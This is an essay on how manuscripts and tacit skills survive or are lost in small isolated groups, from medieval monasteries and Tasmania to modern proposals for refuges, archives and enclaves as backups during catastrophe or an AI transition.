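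Even slow copying makes a refuge much safer. If scribes make one copy per manuscript per century, just enough on average to replace the losses, the chance that a manuscript or any of its descendants survives 200 years rises from about one in seven to one in three. If the text starts with twelve independent copies, its chance of survival rises from 82.5% to 99%. But the monks would have to send some of the new copies elsewhere, because a fire would destroy any that stayed in the same library.

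A text that nobody copies during the 200 years is still in danger when they end, because on average only 1.6 of its twelve manuscripts will be left. If scribes then start copying again at twice the rate of loss, each surviving manuscript's line still has an even chance of dying out. The text therefore has a 0.825 chance of surviving the 200 years, but only about a 0.57 chance of also lasting after that. If scribes copied as quickly relative to losses as Cisne thought they copied Bede, almost any text with one surviving manuscript would be safe. All these calculations assume that someone can still read the surviving book and knows how to make another.

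## Why small isolated groups lose skills

A manuscript of Livy sat on a shelf at the monastery of Lorsch for centuries, and Grynaeus could still read it when he found it in 1527. A skill, by contrast, survives only if someone who has it teaches another person before dying or forgetting it.

### What singers and bomb designers could not write down

The monks' plainchant, the unaccompanied music of the Latin liturgy, is a good example. For centuries they had no way to write its melodies down. Isidore of Seville wrote in his *Etymologies* that sounds perish unless people remember them, because nobody can write them down. Boys learned the chants by ear from older singers, and the whole community sang them every day.

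In the ninth century scribes began to put signs called neumes above the words. The early neumes showed roughly where a melody rose and fell but not by how much, so they mainly helped singers who already knew the tune. In the early eleventh century the Italian monk Guido of Arezzo promoted a staff of lines that fixed the pitch. He claimed he could train a singer in a year or two, when ten had barely been enough before.

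In Spain, notation that recorded exact pitches came too late for most of the old chants. Late in the eleventh century, most Spanish churches replaced their old liturgy with the Roman one, and their singers stopped teaching the old chants. Books with thousands of these melodies survive, but the neumes in them don't show exact pitches, so scholars can reconstruct only about two dozen.

A singer's knowledge of this kind is tacit, meaning people pass it on by practice and example and cannot fully write it down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie that contrasts tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can store and copy in documents or computer files. Much of the skill of reading a foreign language is also tacit, and most of the West lost Greek when nobody was left to teach it.

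MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that tacit knowledge is crucial even to a technology that seems to rest on published physics. They drew on the history of how nuclear weapons spread and the recollections of people who designed them. The physicists of the wartime Manhattan Project had expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's summary in The Independent, Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

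MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the world would in an important but qualified sense have "uninvented" nuclear weapons. A country that wanted them again would be closer to reinventing them than to following instructions. It would still have a large advantage over the first inventors, because it would know that the bomb works and could read their records. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, applies the idea to policy and counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

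### Henrich's model

A group can also lose a skill while its members are still teaching it. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explained how with a model in which everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the last one. Most of them do worse than their teacher. A few do better, through luck or experiment, and the best of these becomes the teacher of the next generation. A large group is more likely to produce such a person, so whether the average rises or falls depends on the size of the group:

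Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

- Δz̄ is the change in the group's average skill, z̄, from one generation to the next.
- N is the number of people who learn from one another.
- α is the amount by which the most common result of copying falls short of the teacher's skill. It is large for skills that are hard to learn.
- β measures how widely the learners' results vary.
- 0.577 is Euler's constant, which appears because Henrich assumed that results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good learners.

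The formula compares a gain with a loss. In a group of N people, the best one is on average β ln N above the mean. The average copy falls short of that person by α − 0.577β. If the gain is larger than the loss, skill builds up over the generations, and if it is smaller, skill drains away. The two are equal at the critical group size:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

With α = 8 and β = 1, the critical size is about 1,670 people. The table gives the critical size for other values of α and β. It also shows what would happen to a community of 50, the upper estimate for Cassiodorus's monastery at Vivarium, if its members learned only from one another.

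| α/β | Critical group size | Change per generation in a group of 50, in units of β |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 83 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 227 | −1.5 |
| 8 | 1,670 | −3.5 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −4.5 |

So in this model, 50 people can maintain an easy craft indefinitely but will gradually lose a hard one, even if they value both equally. Variation in results helps a group keep a skill, because some deviations are improvements. Raising β from 1 to 2 in the first example would reduce the critical size from 1,670 to 31.

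This sensitivity is also a reason not to take the numbers literally. Henrich had no measured values of α and β for any real craft, and hoped that archaeologists would estimate them by experiment. N is not the same as the number of people living in one place. A monk who trained at another abbey, or corresponded with its teachers, belonged to a larger pool than his own house.

### Tasmania and the case against the model

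Henrich built the model to explain the loss of skills in Tasmania. People reached it on foot from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and nets.

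Some of the difference came from loss. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from about 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappear from the record. Fish bones also disappear, about 3,800 years ago, and European visitors reported that the Tasmanians refused fish with disgust. Henrich mentions a rival explanation, that the earlier fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Stone tools meanwhile improved a little, as the model predicts for skills that are easier to learn.

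Henrich started with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, left out children and older adults, and allowed for the division of work between men and women. This left about 800 potential learners for any one craft. He also compared Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, where the climate is at least as harsh. People there lived on similar animals but had bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had never lost contact with the larger populations to their north.

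In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected both the model and the example. Their main theoretical objection was to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents and may later learn from relatives, friends or whoever is nearby. When Vaesen simulated learners who copied only a parent, or who copied the most common behaviour, group size made no difference to skill. Henrich had partly anticipated this objection. If some learners copy their parents and the rest copy the best person, his formula gives slower change, though the critical size stays the same. But his result still requires some people to seek out the best teacher.

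Vaesen and colleagues also point out that skill depends on practice. A group that has lost its most gifted members can make up for it by training longer, and Henrich's account leaves this out.

They argue that bone points are the only artifact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were simple to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. If isolation had caused them to lose the most difficult skills first, they should have lost these before bone points.

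Finally, Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size against at least one other explanation for the complexity of a society's tools or culture. Two found an effect of population size. Six did not, and several of those found that environmental risk mattered instead. The evidence may differ between kinds of society. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. But three years later Mark Collard helped Vaesen write the critique, in which they warn that larger societies also have more specialists, who can spend their time on one difficult craft, and this could produce the same pattern.

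Given these objections, Tasmania should not be used as proof that small groups forget skills, and a critical size calculated from the formula should not be treated as a measured threshold for a monastery. The point about practice is encouraging for small communities with strict habits, because monks who sang for hours each day had far more practice than most people get at anything.

### Experiments on group size and contact

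Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can set the group size. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues at Montpellier had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each player watched a short video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net and then drew one of the two in each of 15 rounds. The game scored each design by how much food it would catch. After every round, players saw their teammates' designs and scores.

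Most players began with worse tools than the ones in the video. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, the final designs in groups of 8 and 16 were as good as the originals or better. Groups of the two sizes did about equally well, so the benefit of adding people may level off.

The net was the more complex tool, and small groups were more likely to abandon it. By the last round, eight of the two-person groups were drawing only arrowheads, compared with five groups of four, two groups of eight and one group of sixteen. In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had performed worse than smaller ones. They reasoned that even more of the sixteen-person groups should have had at least one person still making nets. In *Derex et al. reply*, Derex and his co-authors (2014) answered that individuals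 in larger groups were, if anything, more likely to use the net, though the difference was not statistically significant. They added that group size is supposed to work by providing more people who might keep a skill. This point is more relevant to a community that wants to preserve a craft, since one competent net-maker in sixteen is enough to teach the next generation.

Other experiments disagree about whether learners benefit from more teachers, but two found that they do. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi gave jigsaw puzzles to 80 people and found that those who learned from three predecessors did better than those who learned from one. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that when Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had people learn complicated knots, five teachers gave much better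 results than one.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite with 543 students who made paper planes. Each "generation" studied planes made by one, two or four members of the previous generation, then built its own. Over eight generations, flight distance increased by 1.21 metres in the chains that studied one person's planes, but did not reliably improve in the chains that studied two or four people's.

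Fay and colleagues think the extra planes overloaded people's memory, because each participant had to look at all of them. In the net and knot experiments, players could pick out the most successful person and ignore the others. If this is right, a large community helps a learner find a good teacher, but people learn better from one teacher at a time.

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) kept group size constant and changed who could see whom. They put 144 students into groups of six and asked them to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Players combined three ingredients at a time, and certain combinations unlocked new and better ingredients. Discoveries followed two separate lines, A and B. To get past the third step on either line, a group needed the third ingredient from both.

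Twelve groups were fully connected, so after each of the 72 trials every player saw what the other five had done. The other twelve were partly connected. Each was split into three pairs, and for the first 36 trials players saw only their partner's work. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three trials before returning to their own.

| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
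|---|---|---|
| Reached the third step on line A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Reached the third step on line B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Reached both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups were ahead early on. But everyone copied each discovery as soon as someone made it, so the whole group followed the same line of development until it got stuck. The separate pairs often followed different lines, which visitors could then combine. All seven partly connected groups that had both ingredients combined them.

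This resembles what happened when Irish scholars, with their unusual training in grammar, reached the Frankish libraries. But the experiment is a weaker argument for isolation than it may seem, because the gains came only after the visits began, and players could not forget a recipe when a click on the screen brought it back. Derex and Boyd warn that small isolated groups should lose more skills outside the laboratory, and that the best level of contact is probably somewhere between isolation and full contact. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, likewise conclude that groups accumulate most at intermediate levels of separation.

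### Long gaps between uses

Henrich's model is about how many people learn a skill, but recent work suggests that how often they use it can matter more. *Use it or lose it* (Arinyo i Prats, Sandgathe and colleagues, 2025) examines why Neanderthals at several European sites left less evidence of fire in cold periods, when they would have needed it most. One hypothesis is that some groups could not make fire and took it from wildfires, which became rarer in the cold. The researchers asked whether such a group could forget how to use wildfires even though it still occasionally came across them.

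In their model, the number of experts shrinks steadily while a skill goes unused and returns to its maximum as soon as the group uses the skill again. If the number falls below one before the next wildfire, the skill is lost. For most of the values they tried, loss was more likely than survival. The number of experts had the least influence of the factors they tested. The rate of forgetting and the time between uses mattered much more, and irregular gaps were the most harmful.

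Suppose a group loses half its experts, through forgetting or death, every five years it goes without practicing a skill. Eight experts would dwindle to one after 15 years. Starting with sixteen would add only five years, while halving the rate of loss would add fifteen. The skill would survive if the eight experts used it exactly every ten years, but a single gap of 16 years would end it.

The study shows that this kind of loss is plausible but does not prove that it happened to Neanderthals. Some groups of modern people, however, have lost the ability to make fire. The Sirionó of Bolivia told ethnographers that they had once made fire by friction but no longer knew how. When all their fires went out, they raided nearby settlements for a new one.

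A monastery was therefore very unlikely to lose a skill it used daily, such as singing, but was at risk of losing anything its monks did only once in a generation. A small house might need a stone vault once in fifty years, and unless its masons also worked elsewhere, the next vault would have to be built by people who had never seen one built. Skills are forgotten at the same rate whether they fall out of use because nobody needs them or because a machine, such as an AI system, now does the work.

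### How the Polar Inuit got their tools back

Specialists can keep difficult crafts alive, but they also make a small group more fragile. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, a study based on a mathematical model, suggests that the few thousand Norse settlers of Greenland may have been too few to support a society of specialized farmers once they lost touch with other Norse populations. The settlers disappeared near the end of the fifteenth century. The Inuit, who had fewer specialized occupations, may have found it easier to survive in small numbers.

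The Polar Inuit, or Inughuit, of far north-west Greenland lost several important tools. *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018) recounts that when the British explorer John Ross met them in 1818, they believed they were alone in the universe. Visitors in the middle of the century found that they had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters (pronged fishing spears). Arinyo i Prats and colleagues repeat the Inughuit's own explanation, which was that an epidemic in the 1820s had killed the elders, who knew the most, and that the survivors remembered these tools but could not make them.

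Immigrants brought the skills back. A man called Qillarsuaq left southern Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, after a killing in the early 1840s. He fled north after a second killing and reached the Inughuit in the early 1860s, according to *Living in an oasis*. He and his companions taught the Inughuit to make and use the missing tools again. Qillarsuaq decided to leave after about six years, so the lessons cannot have taken very long.

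The epidemic of the 1820s may not fully explain why the Inughuit lost the kayak. *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2017) notes that scholars had thought the loss came before the nineteenth century, too early for the epidemic to have caused it. The paper also gives a surprisingly recent radiocarbon date for an old kayak found in the region in 1921. So it is unclear when the Inughuit stopped building kayaks, and whether they lost them all at once.

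The Inughuit's recovery of kayak building is better documented than its loss. They badly needed kayaks and knew that their ancestors had used them, but they could not work out how to build one without help from people from Baffin Island, where builders had never stopped. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* also suggests that outside contact preserves skills. In its simulations of Central African hunter-gatherers, even sparse populations kept their useful skills through bad periods, provided that they picked up skills from distant groups at least as fast as they lost their own.

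## From history to proposal: monasteries as a model for the future, 1950s to 2026

The travellers from Baffin Island who taught the Inughuit to build kayaks again had not planned to be a backup, and neither had most medieval monks. Since the mid-twentieth century, novelists, philosophers and researchers have imagined communities designed to serve as backups, and several cite the monasteries as a precedent.

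Two American novels made the idea familiar. In Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* (1951), the mathematician Hari Seldon predicts that the galactic empire will fall and 30,000 years of barbarism will follow. He sends scholars to a planet at the edge of the galaxy to write an encyclopedia, hoping to cut the dark age to 1,000 years. In a recording played fifty years later, Seldon tells their successors that the encyclopedia was a pretext. He had wanted a small state with technical skills that its neighbours would lose and then depend on.

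Walter M. Miller, who took part in the bombing of Montecassino in 1944, wrote about monks in his novel *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959). After a nuclear war, mobs kill scientists and burn books, and a monastery in the American desert collects and copies the surviving scraps. One monk spends fifteen years on an illuminated copy of a circuit diagram he cannot understand. Centuries later, a visiting scholar reads the collection and recognizes its uses. Utopia or Dystopia's *Knowledge and Power, Or Dark Thoughts In Winter* recounts the novel's ending, in which there is another nuclear war and a party of monks leaves for planets around nearby stars. Miller's monks have more in common with those of Lorsch, who kept their Livy until a visitor wanted it, than with Cahill's scribes. But they are unusually devoted to texts they cannot use, since medieval monks often erased such texts.

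### Another Saint Benedict

Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish-born philosopher, opened *After Virtue* (1981) by imagining a catastrophe much like Miller's. Rioters burn laboratories and kill physicists, and a later generation tries to revive science from half-chapters and single pages. People recite the surviving formulas without the theories and skills that once gave them meaning. MacIntyre thought moral language was already in this condition. People still argued about justice and duty, but they had lost the shared idea of human purpose, going back to Aristotle, that once gave them a way to settle such arguments.

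MacIntyre argues that people acquire virtues through practices, cooperative activities such as farming, chess or physics whose standards a beginner learns by taking part. A library cannot sustain a practice, so he wanted communities. At the end of the book he recalls that as Rome declined, men and women of good will stopped trying to preserve the empire and built new forms of community in which moral life could survive. He concludes that people today are waiting for "another—doubtless very different—St. Benedict."

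This version of the history presents monks as founders and does not depend on who copied Virgil. MacIntyre warned in the same passage that comparisons with the fall of Rome can be very misleading. His chronology is loose, because the last western emperor in Italy lost his throne a few years before Benedict was born. His main point about Benedict is sound, since the Rule gave monks a way of life that outlasted the destruction of Montecassino. His argument about moral language would be just as strong without that point.

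The cultural historian Morris Berman relied more heavily on the comparison with Rome. In *The Twilight of American Culture* (2000), he argued that the United States was in a similar decline, with growing inequality, falling literacy and a culture that corporations had emptied of content. He proposed a "monastic option", in which individuals would preserve what they valued through their own work, without fame. They would not form an organization, because he thought it would soon become part of the problem. According to a summary on the blog Tufluvians (2016), he thought older culture survived after Rome by chance, not because anyone intended it to. His example was Eriugena, who rose from obscurity to the court of Charles the Bald and left no disciples.

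Berman's option needs some of the history to be true, because it asks people to work for readers they will never meet. The rediscovery of Lucretius after five centuries of neglect offers some encouragement. Chance also affected which texts survived, as models of manuscript survival show, though Virgil had far better odds than Catullus because teachers wanted his work. The lone preserver is the least supported part of the plan. Monasteries were organizations with rules and recruits, and Vivarium, which relied on one learned man, soon closed.

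John Michael Greer, who writes about the decline of industrial society, argued in a 2008 essay that only religion consistently gives people a strong enough motive to preserve knowledge for a future they will not see (quoted in The Teeming Brain's *Quote of the day*, 2009). In Baghdad, however, patrons paid for translations because they wanted medicine and astrology. Greer also wrote that the monks who copied old texts had chosen a life even poorer than a peasant's. Individual monks did give up property, but their abbeys needed land and herds to supply hundreds of skins for a single Bible.

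Rod Dreher, an American journalist, turned MacIntyre's last sentence into a programme. *The Benedict Option* (2017) addresses conservative Christians, who in Dreher's view had lost the political struggle over marriage and sexuality and were about to lose their children to secular culture. He visited the monks of Norcia, Benedict's birthplace, and adapted habits from the Rule for lay families, including regular prayer, manual work, hospitality and staying in one place. He advised parents to leave the public schools, start classical Christian ones and keep smartphones away from their children.

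Many reviewers read the book as a call to retreat. David Brooks, in the *New York Times*, considered it the most important religious book of the decade but accused Dreher of surrendering too early. He preferred a pluralism in which believers keep their convictions and live among people who do not share them. The philosopher James K. A. Smith, in the *Washington Post*, found the book alarmist. Dreher replied that he was not telling anyone to hide in the hills. He wanted Christians to step back far enough to become different from their neighbours, since otherwise they would have nothing to offer.

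In Dreher's account, the monasteries kept faith and learning alive through the Dark Ages and prepared the recovery of the West. His programme depends on the claim that a community which first secures its own way of life can later change the society around it, whether or not it also preserves books. The medieval evidence for this claim is mixed. The Rule of St Benedict spread across Europe, but the abbeys that recopied Latin literature did so when a king wanted schools.

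MacIntyre rejected Dreher's reading of him. In a prologue to the 2007 edition of *After Virtue*, he had already explained that Benedict's achievement was a new kind of institution, a monastery of prayer, learning and labour, around which other communities could flourish. When asked about the Benedict Option in 2017, he said he had meant a new kind of engagement with the social order, not a withdrawal from it. Tours and Corbie, which copied books from the court and exchanged them with other abbeys, fit MacIntyre's description better than Dreher's.

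Some admirers of monasteries think the books monks copied hardly matter. Kennedy (2026), in *Monasteries offer 'warmth of peace' to a frozen age*, repeats the story that monks rescued the classics and cites Cahill, but then quotes the Trappist writer Thomas Merton, who called guarding the classics one of the "insignificant by-products" of Benedictine life. Kennedy hopes that monasteries and retreat houses will preserve silence, patience and compassion, which they could do whether or not monks had saved any books.

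### Refuges for survivors

Researchers who study global catastrophes ask instead how a few people could survive a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact and rebuild afterwards.

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson assumed that humanity needs about 100 survivors living near one another to avoid extinction. Groups of about seventy seem to have settled Polynesia and the Americas. In his illustrative model, the yearly chance of an event that leaves fewer than 100 people alive is one in 500,000, while the chance of one that kills everybody is less than one in three million. Most of these events would therefore leave some survivors, but too few, and a refuge could supply the rest.

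Hanson imagines secret, well-stocked rooms deep in a mine. They could hold libraries and machines, but he gives these a low priority because 100 people cannot run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one. The machines would break down, and most of the books would have little practical use. He suggests filling the refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with their tools. These people could take turns in the refuge and spend the rest of their time in a protected region, where they would practice their skills. He expects that humanity could start again from this group and regain its present numbers and productivity within 20,000 years.

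In *Existential Risks* (2014), the philosopher Karim Jebari borrows the engineering idea of independent safety barriers, each strong enough to prevent disaster if the others fail. He proposes underground shelters that are always occupied, because people who arrive late could bring in a disease with a long incubation period. Each would have about 150 residents aged 18 to 40, drafted like jurors and replaced every year or so, with a small crew of engineers, doctors, psychologists and horticulturalists. A small nuclear reactor would power indoor farms for decades. Unlike Hanson, Jebari wants the shelters to hold practical manuals and databases with as much science, technology and culture as possible. He compares the cost to that of a two-billion-dollar submarine, but allows that a shelter might cost ten times as much.

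Jebari thinks such shelters would help in a wide range of disasters, including unforeseen ones. They would be less effective at preserving difficult skills, because someone who serves for a year cannot learn what a medieval singer took ten years to learn.

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, is more sceptical. He points out that a refuge helps only if the catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilization recover in a way that survivors elsewhere could not. Many proposed catastrophes don't meet these conditions. Runaway AI or another powerful hostile force would probably destroy the refuge too, while earthquakes and hurricanes leave most of humanity alive. For many of the others, submarines, private shelters and the homelands of more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already serve as accidental refuges.

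Beckstead also doubts Hanson's plan for hunters and farmers, because a social collapse would leave plenty of both outside the refuge. He sees more promise in keeping a group isolated, or in keeping people with the right skills and supplies together while other survivors are scattered. A refuge might preserve something rare if the economic historian Joel Mokyr is right that industrial civilization grew out of an unusual set of cultural practices around science. People who still had those practices would then be more likely than others to rebuild it, though they might fail. Beckstead guesses that ordinary work on biosecurity, nuclear security and food supplies would do more good than refuges. He leaves slow cultural change, such as falling fertility, out of his analysis because he thinks refuges could do little about it.

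In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) are more hopeful about refuges that meet the right design criteria, above all isolation.

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who work on health and catastrophic risk in New Zealand, consider whole countries. In 2019 they ranked 20 island nations as places from which people could rebuild a technological society after a pandemic, and New Zealand came second, according to the University of Otago. They later turned to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. In *Islands, nuclear winter and trade disruption*, they estimate that in a severe case only five of 38 island nations could still grow enough food for their people: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Australia could feed another 85 million people. Peer review later changed some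 of the figures but not the main conclusions.

They compare 13 factors, including food, energy, manufacturing, education and social cohesion, and conclude that New Zealand's greatest weakness is its dependence on trade. Without imported fuel and spare parts, it might slide back to something like eighteenth-century farming, and they admit that earlier work, including their own, may not have given this risk enough weight. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review that Boyd co-wrote, found no place resilient to every kind of global catastrophe. Australia does best, but even it would need trade and international cooperation. Early medieval Ireland faced a similar trade-off, because the sea kept out books as well as armies.

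None of this research relies on the example of the monks. Hanson mentions Rome as one of several collapses, Jebari's medieval example is a fortress with a moat, and the case for islands depends on climate and crop models.

### Archives of text

An archive preserves what people wrote but, unlike a refuge, does not keep the people alive. In 2020 the software company GitHub put 21 terabytes of public code on reels of film and stored them in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. It designed this Arctic Code Vault to last 1,000 years and included a guide for readers who might not know what software was. Centauri Dreams (2018) describes the Apkallu Initiative, a plan for an artefact that would help small groups of survivors restart civilization. The Long Now Foundation is assembling the Manual for Civilization, a library with the same purpose.

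*Doomsday*, a Scientific American comment on earlier plans for libraries in the Arctic and on the moon, objects that science, medicine and engineering are partly oral traditions, which depend on people passing skills to one another. Rogers, in *Preserving the Blueprint*, cites the writer Lewis Dartnell's partial remedy of storing the instructions for basic technologies first, so that readers can work their way up to the rest. This would help, but the weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi studied had excellent records and still relied on skills that nobody had written down.

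An archive is enough only while its readers have the skills to use it. Grynaeus could read the Lorsch Livy, but nobody can now sing most of the old Spanish chants from their neumes.

In *Long Lived Institutions*, Burja puts more trust in organizations. He counts at least 12 dark ages in recorded history and says that monasteries, universities and libraries can outlast a collapse and preserve knowledge. His examples are by definition institutions that lasted, so they leave out monasteries that did not, such as Vivarium.

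### Douthat's bottleneck

In the April 2025 *New York Times* essay *An Age of Extinction is Coming, Here's How to Survive*, the columnist Ross Douthat argues that digital life is forcing humanity through a bottleneck, the biologists' term for a period that only part of a population survives. In his account, people first accept virtual substitutes for dating, friendship, reading and worship. The substitutes are often worse, but they are easier and more distracting, so people keep returning to them and pass on the older habits only weakly. Eventually ordinary local life seems obsolete. Douthat expects AI to intensify every stage.

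Douthat concludes that people can no longer count on passing on a culture without thinking about it. Languages, churches, art forms and even families will survive only among those who are deliberate and "a little bit fanatical" about them. He tells readers to have children, practise a religion, found schools and support the local theatre, but he doesn't ask them to leave the modern world. In the Reason interview *Ross Douthat* (2025), he said that he assumed the technology would stay and wanted people to master it. He also agreed that some of the trends, such as distrust of institutions, are much older than the internet.

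Douthat's essay does not use the medieval story. The only Irish people in it are nineteenth-century nationalists, whom he recommends as models for small nations. His argument depends on whether digital life is now weakening the passing on of culture.

A student reply, Politics at NYU's *Culture Isn't Dying. You're Just Not Looking Hard Enough*, rejects the word "extinction" because cultures change and adapt. It points to raves in churches and young people recommending novels to one another on TikTok. It says Douthat treats technology as a force outside human control, but accepts his call to be deliberate about what to pass on.

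Both descriptions can be true of the same events. Church music in Spain adapted when the Roman liturgy arrived, but nearly all the old melodies were lost. A culture that adapts well can still lose particular works and skills, and the reply gives no reason to think those will survive unless people work to preserve them.

### Hanson's insular heirs

Hanson has since moved from sudden catastrophes to a slow one, which he calls cultural drift. He argues that the world once had many small cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to die out. Today's global culture faces much less of this selection, so bad customs can accumulate, and he sees falling birth rates as the clearest sign that they have. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* summarizes his forecast that population will fall, innovation will stop in about 50 to 100 years, and the descendants of insular groups with many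 children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews), will need centuries to build a new civilization.

In *Are We A Tower of Babel?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks what these heirs might want to keep. He expects them to distrust dense cities, secular institutions and full human-level AI. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has instead considered communities that would use AI to shield themselves. Hanson thinks the heirs might accept new materials, energy sources and other inventions that leave small communities in charge, and he advises people who want their innovations to last to work on those. The new civilization might not last either. In October 2026, Hanson wrote that civilizations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find gentler ways to drive adaptation than mass death and fragmentation.

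His Roman parallel is with the early Christians, who disliked the empire and grew as it declined, not with the monks. He also names falling fertility as the main cause of Rome's fall, although historians mostly debate invasion, settlement and taxes. One reader commented that the parallel depends on how one views the Byzantine empire, which was thoroughly Christian and survived until 1453.

The forecast depends on insular groups continuing to have large families and keeping most of their children for a very long time, not on any of this history. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* predicts that fertility elsewhere will not fall far enough for the Amish and Mennonites to dominate within two centuries. Even if Hanson is right, these groups would become dominant without any duty to preserve the world's culture. They would keep what they had a use for, as the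 scribes of Bobbio did when they washed a text by Cicero off its parchment and copied one by Augustine in its place.

### Monasteries for the humanities

Jared Henderson makes the most literal proposal in *The Future of the Humanities Looks Like Monasteries*. He starts with Princeton's decision to put professors in the room during exams for the first time since 1893, because AI had made cheating too easy. He reasons that if students can get through college with AI, employers can no longer learn much from a degree, and states may stop paying for universities. People could still teach themselves philosophy or literature, but they have always relied on scholars to produce and select what they read, and those scholars will need somewhere to live.

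Henderson suggests secular monasteries, where people who choose an odd and rather isolated life would teach and do research. They would be poorer than professors and fly to fewer conferences. He adapts the motto "prayer and labour" to "research and labour", and imagines scholars who farm or brew beer so they have time to read Plato. He would welcome an end to the pressure to publish quickly on small topics.

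This proposal borrows the monks' daily routine but not their rescue of books, so it does not depend on Cahill's account being right. It does rely on an oversimplified picture of how monasteries supported themselves. The motto "ora et labora" (pray and work) does not appear in Benedict's Rule, and the great abbeys lived largely on land, rents and gifts, with tenants doing much of the farm work. A community of scholars that relied on a brewery and had no endowment would have less time for study than the monks of Corbie had.

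The Point, a magazine of essays and criticism, compares AI's possible effect on language to what happened to the Crow nation of the American plains. After the Crow moved to a reservation in 1884, young men still used the old term for acts of bravery in war, but the way of life that gave it meaning had ended. The magazine's editors fear that words such as "merit" and "authenticity" could lose their meaning in the same way if nobody can say any longer why it matters who wrote an essay or a love letter. MacIntyre had made a similar point about moral language, and neither argument depends on monasteries having saved anything.

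The editors want protected places where people read, write and talk without AI, but not scholarly sanctuaries where a select few study the remains of a defeated civilization. They mention reading groups in the Catskill Mountains that ban digital technology, and the poet Dan Chiasson's hope of making classrooms more like communes or religious orders. In their view, these protected places must also train people who will go on using the concepts outside. The monks of Qenneshre did this when they trained translators and bishops.

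## Could enclaves serve as backups in an AI transition?

An enclave is a community that limits outside influence in order to keep its own values and way of life. A backup is a separate store of knowledge or practice that survives the failure of the main one and can restore it. How well an enclave could serve as a backup depends on what it happens to keep and on what goes wrong elsewhere. The medieval cases suggest five requirements:

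1. The community holds the thing. If Ireland had no copy of Horace in 600, no Irish monk could have saved his poems.
2. It does not fail from the same cause as everyone else. Twelve copies of a book in one building burn together.
3. It keeps practising. Spanish churches kept books of their old chants, but the singers stopped singing them.
4. Other people can later understand what it kept. Texts in the script of southern Italy were slow to find readers in the north.
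5. Someone outside wants it back. Lorsch's Livy did nothing for other readers until Grynaeus found it.

The two main alternatives to an enclave are an archive and a rule that requires people in ordinary jobs to keep doing some of their work without AI. The best choice among the three depends on the kind of disruption: a breakdown of digital infrastructure, a gradual loss of skill because AI does the work, cultural change driven by AI media and persuasion, or control of society by AI systems or a few people.

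### A breakdown of digital infrastructure

A war, a large cyberattack or a long interruption in chip supply could shut down data centres and networks. People would lose their AI systems and most of their records, including many of the instructions for repairing the damage, but they would not immediately forget what they knew.

In a short breakdown, the main problem is to keep hospitals, payments and deliveries running, which an enclave in the countryside cannot do for a city. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilizational risks from AI, points out that an organization may have the legal right to switch off an AI system but be unable to do so because it has no workable alternative. It recommends independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for changing over, all of which a rule can require.

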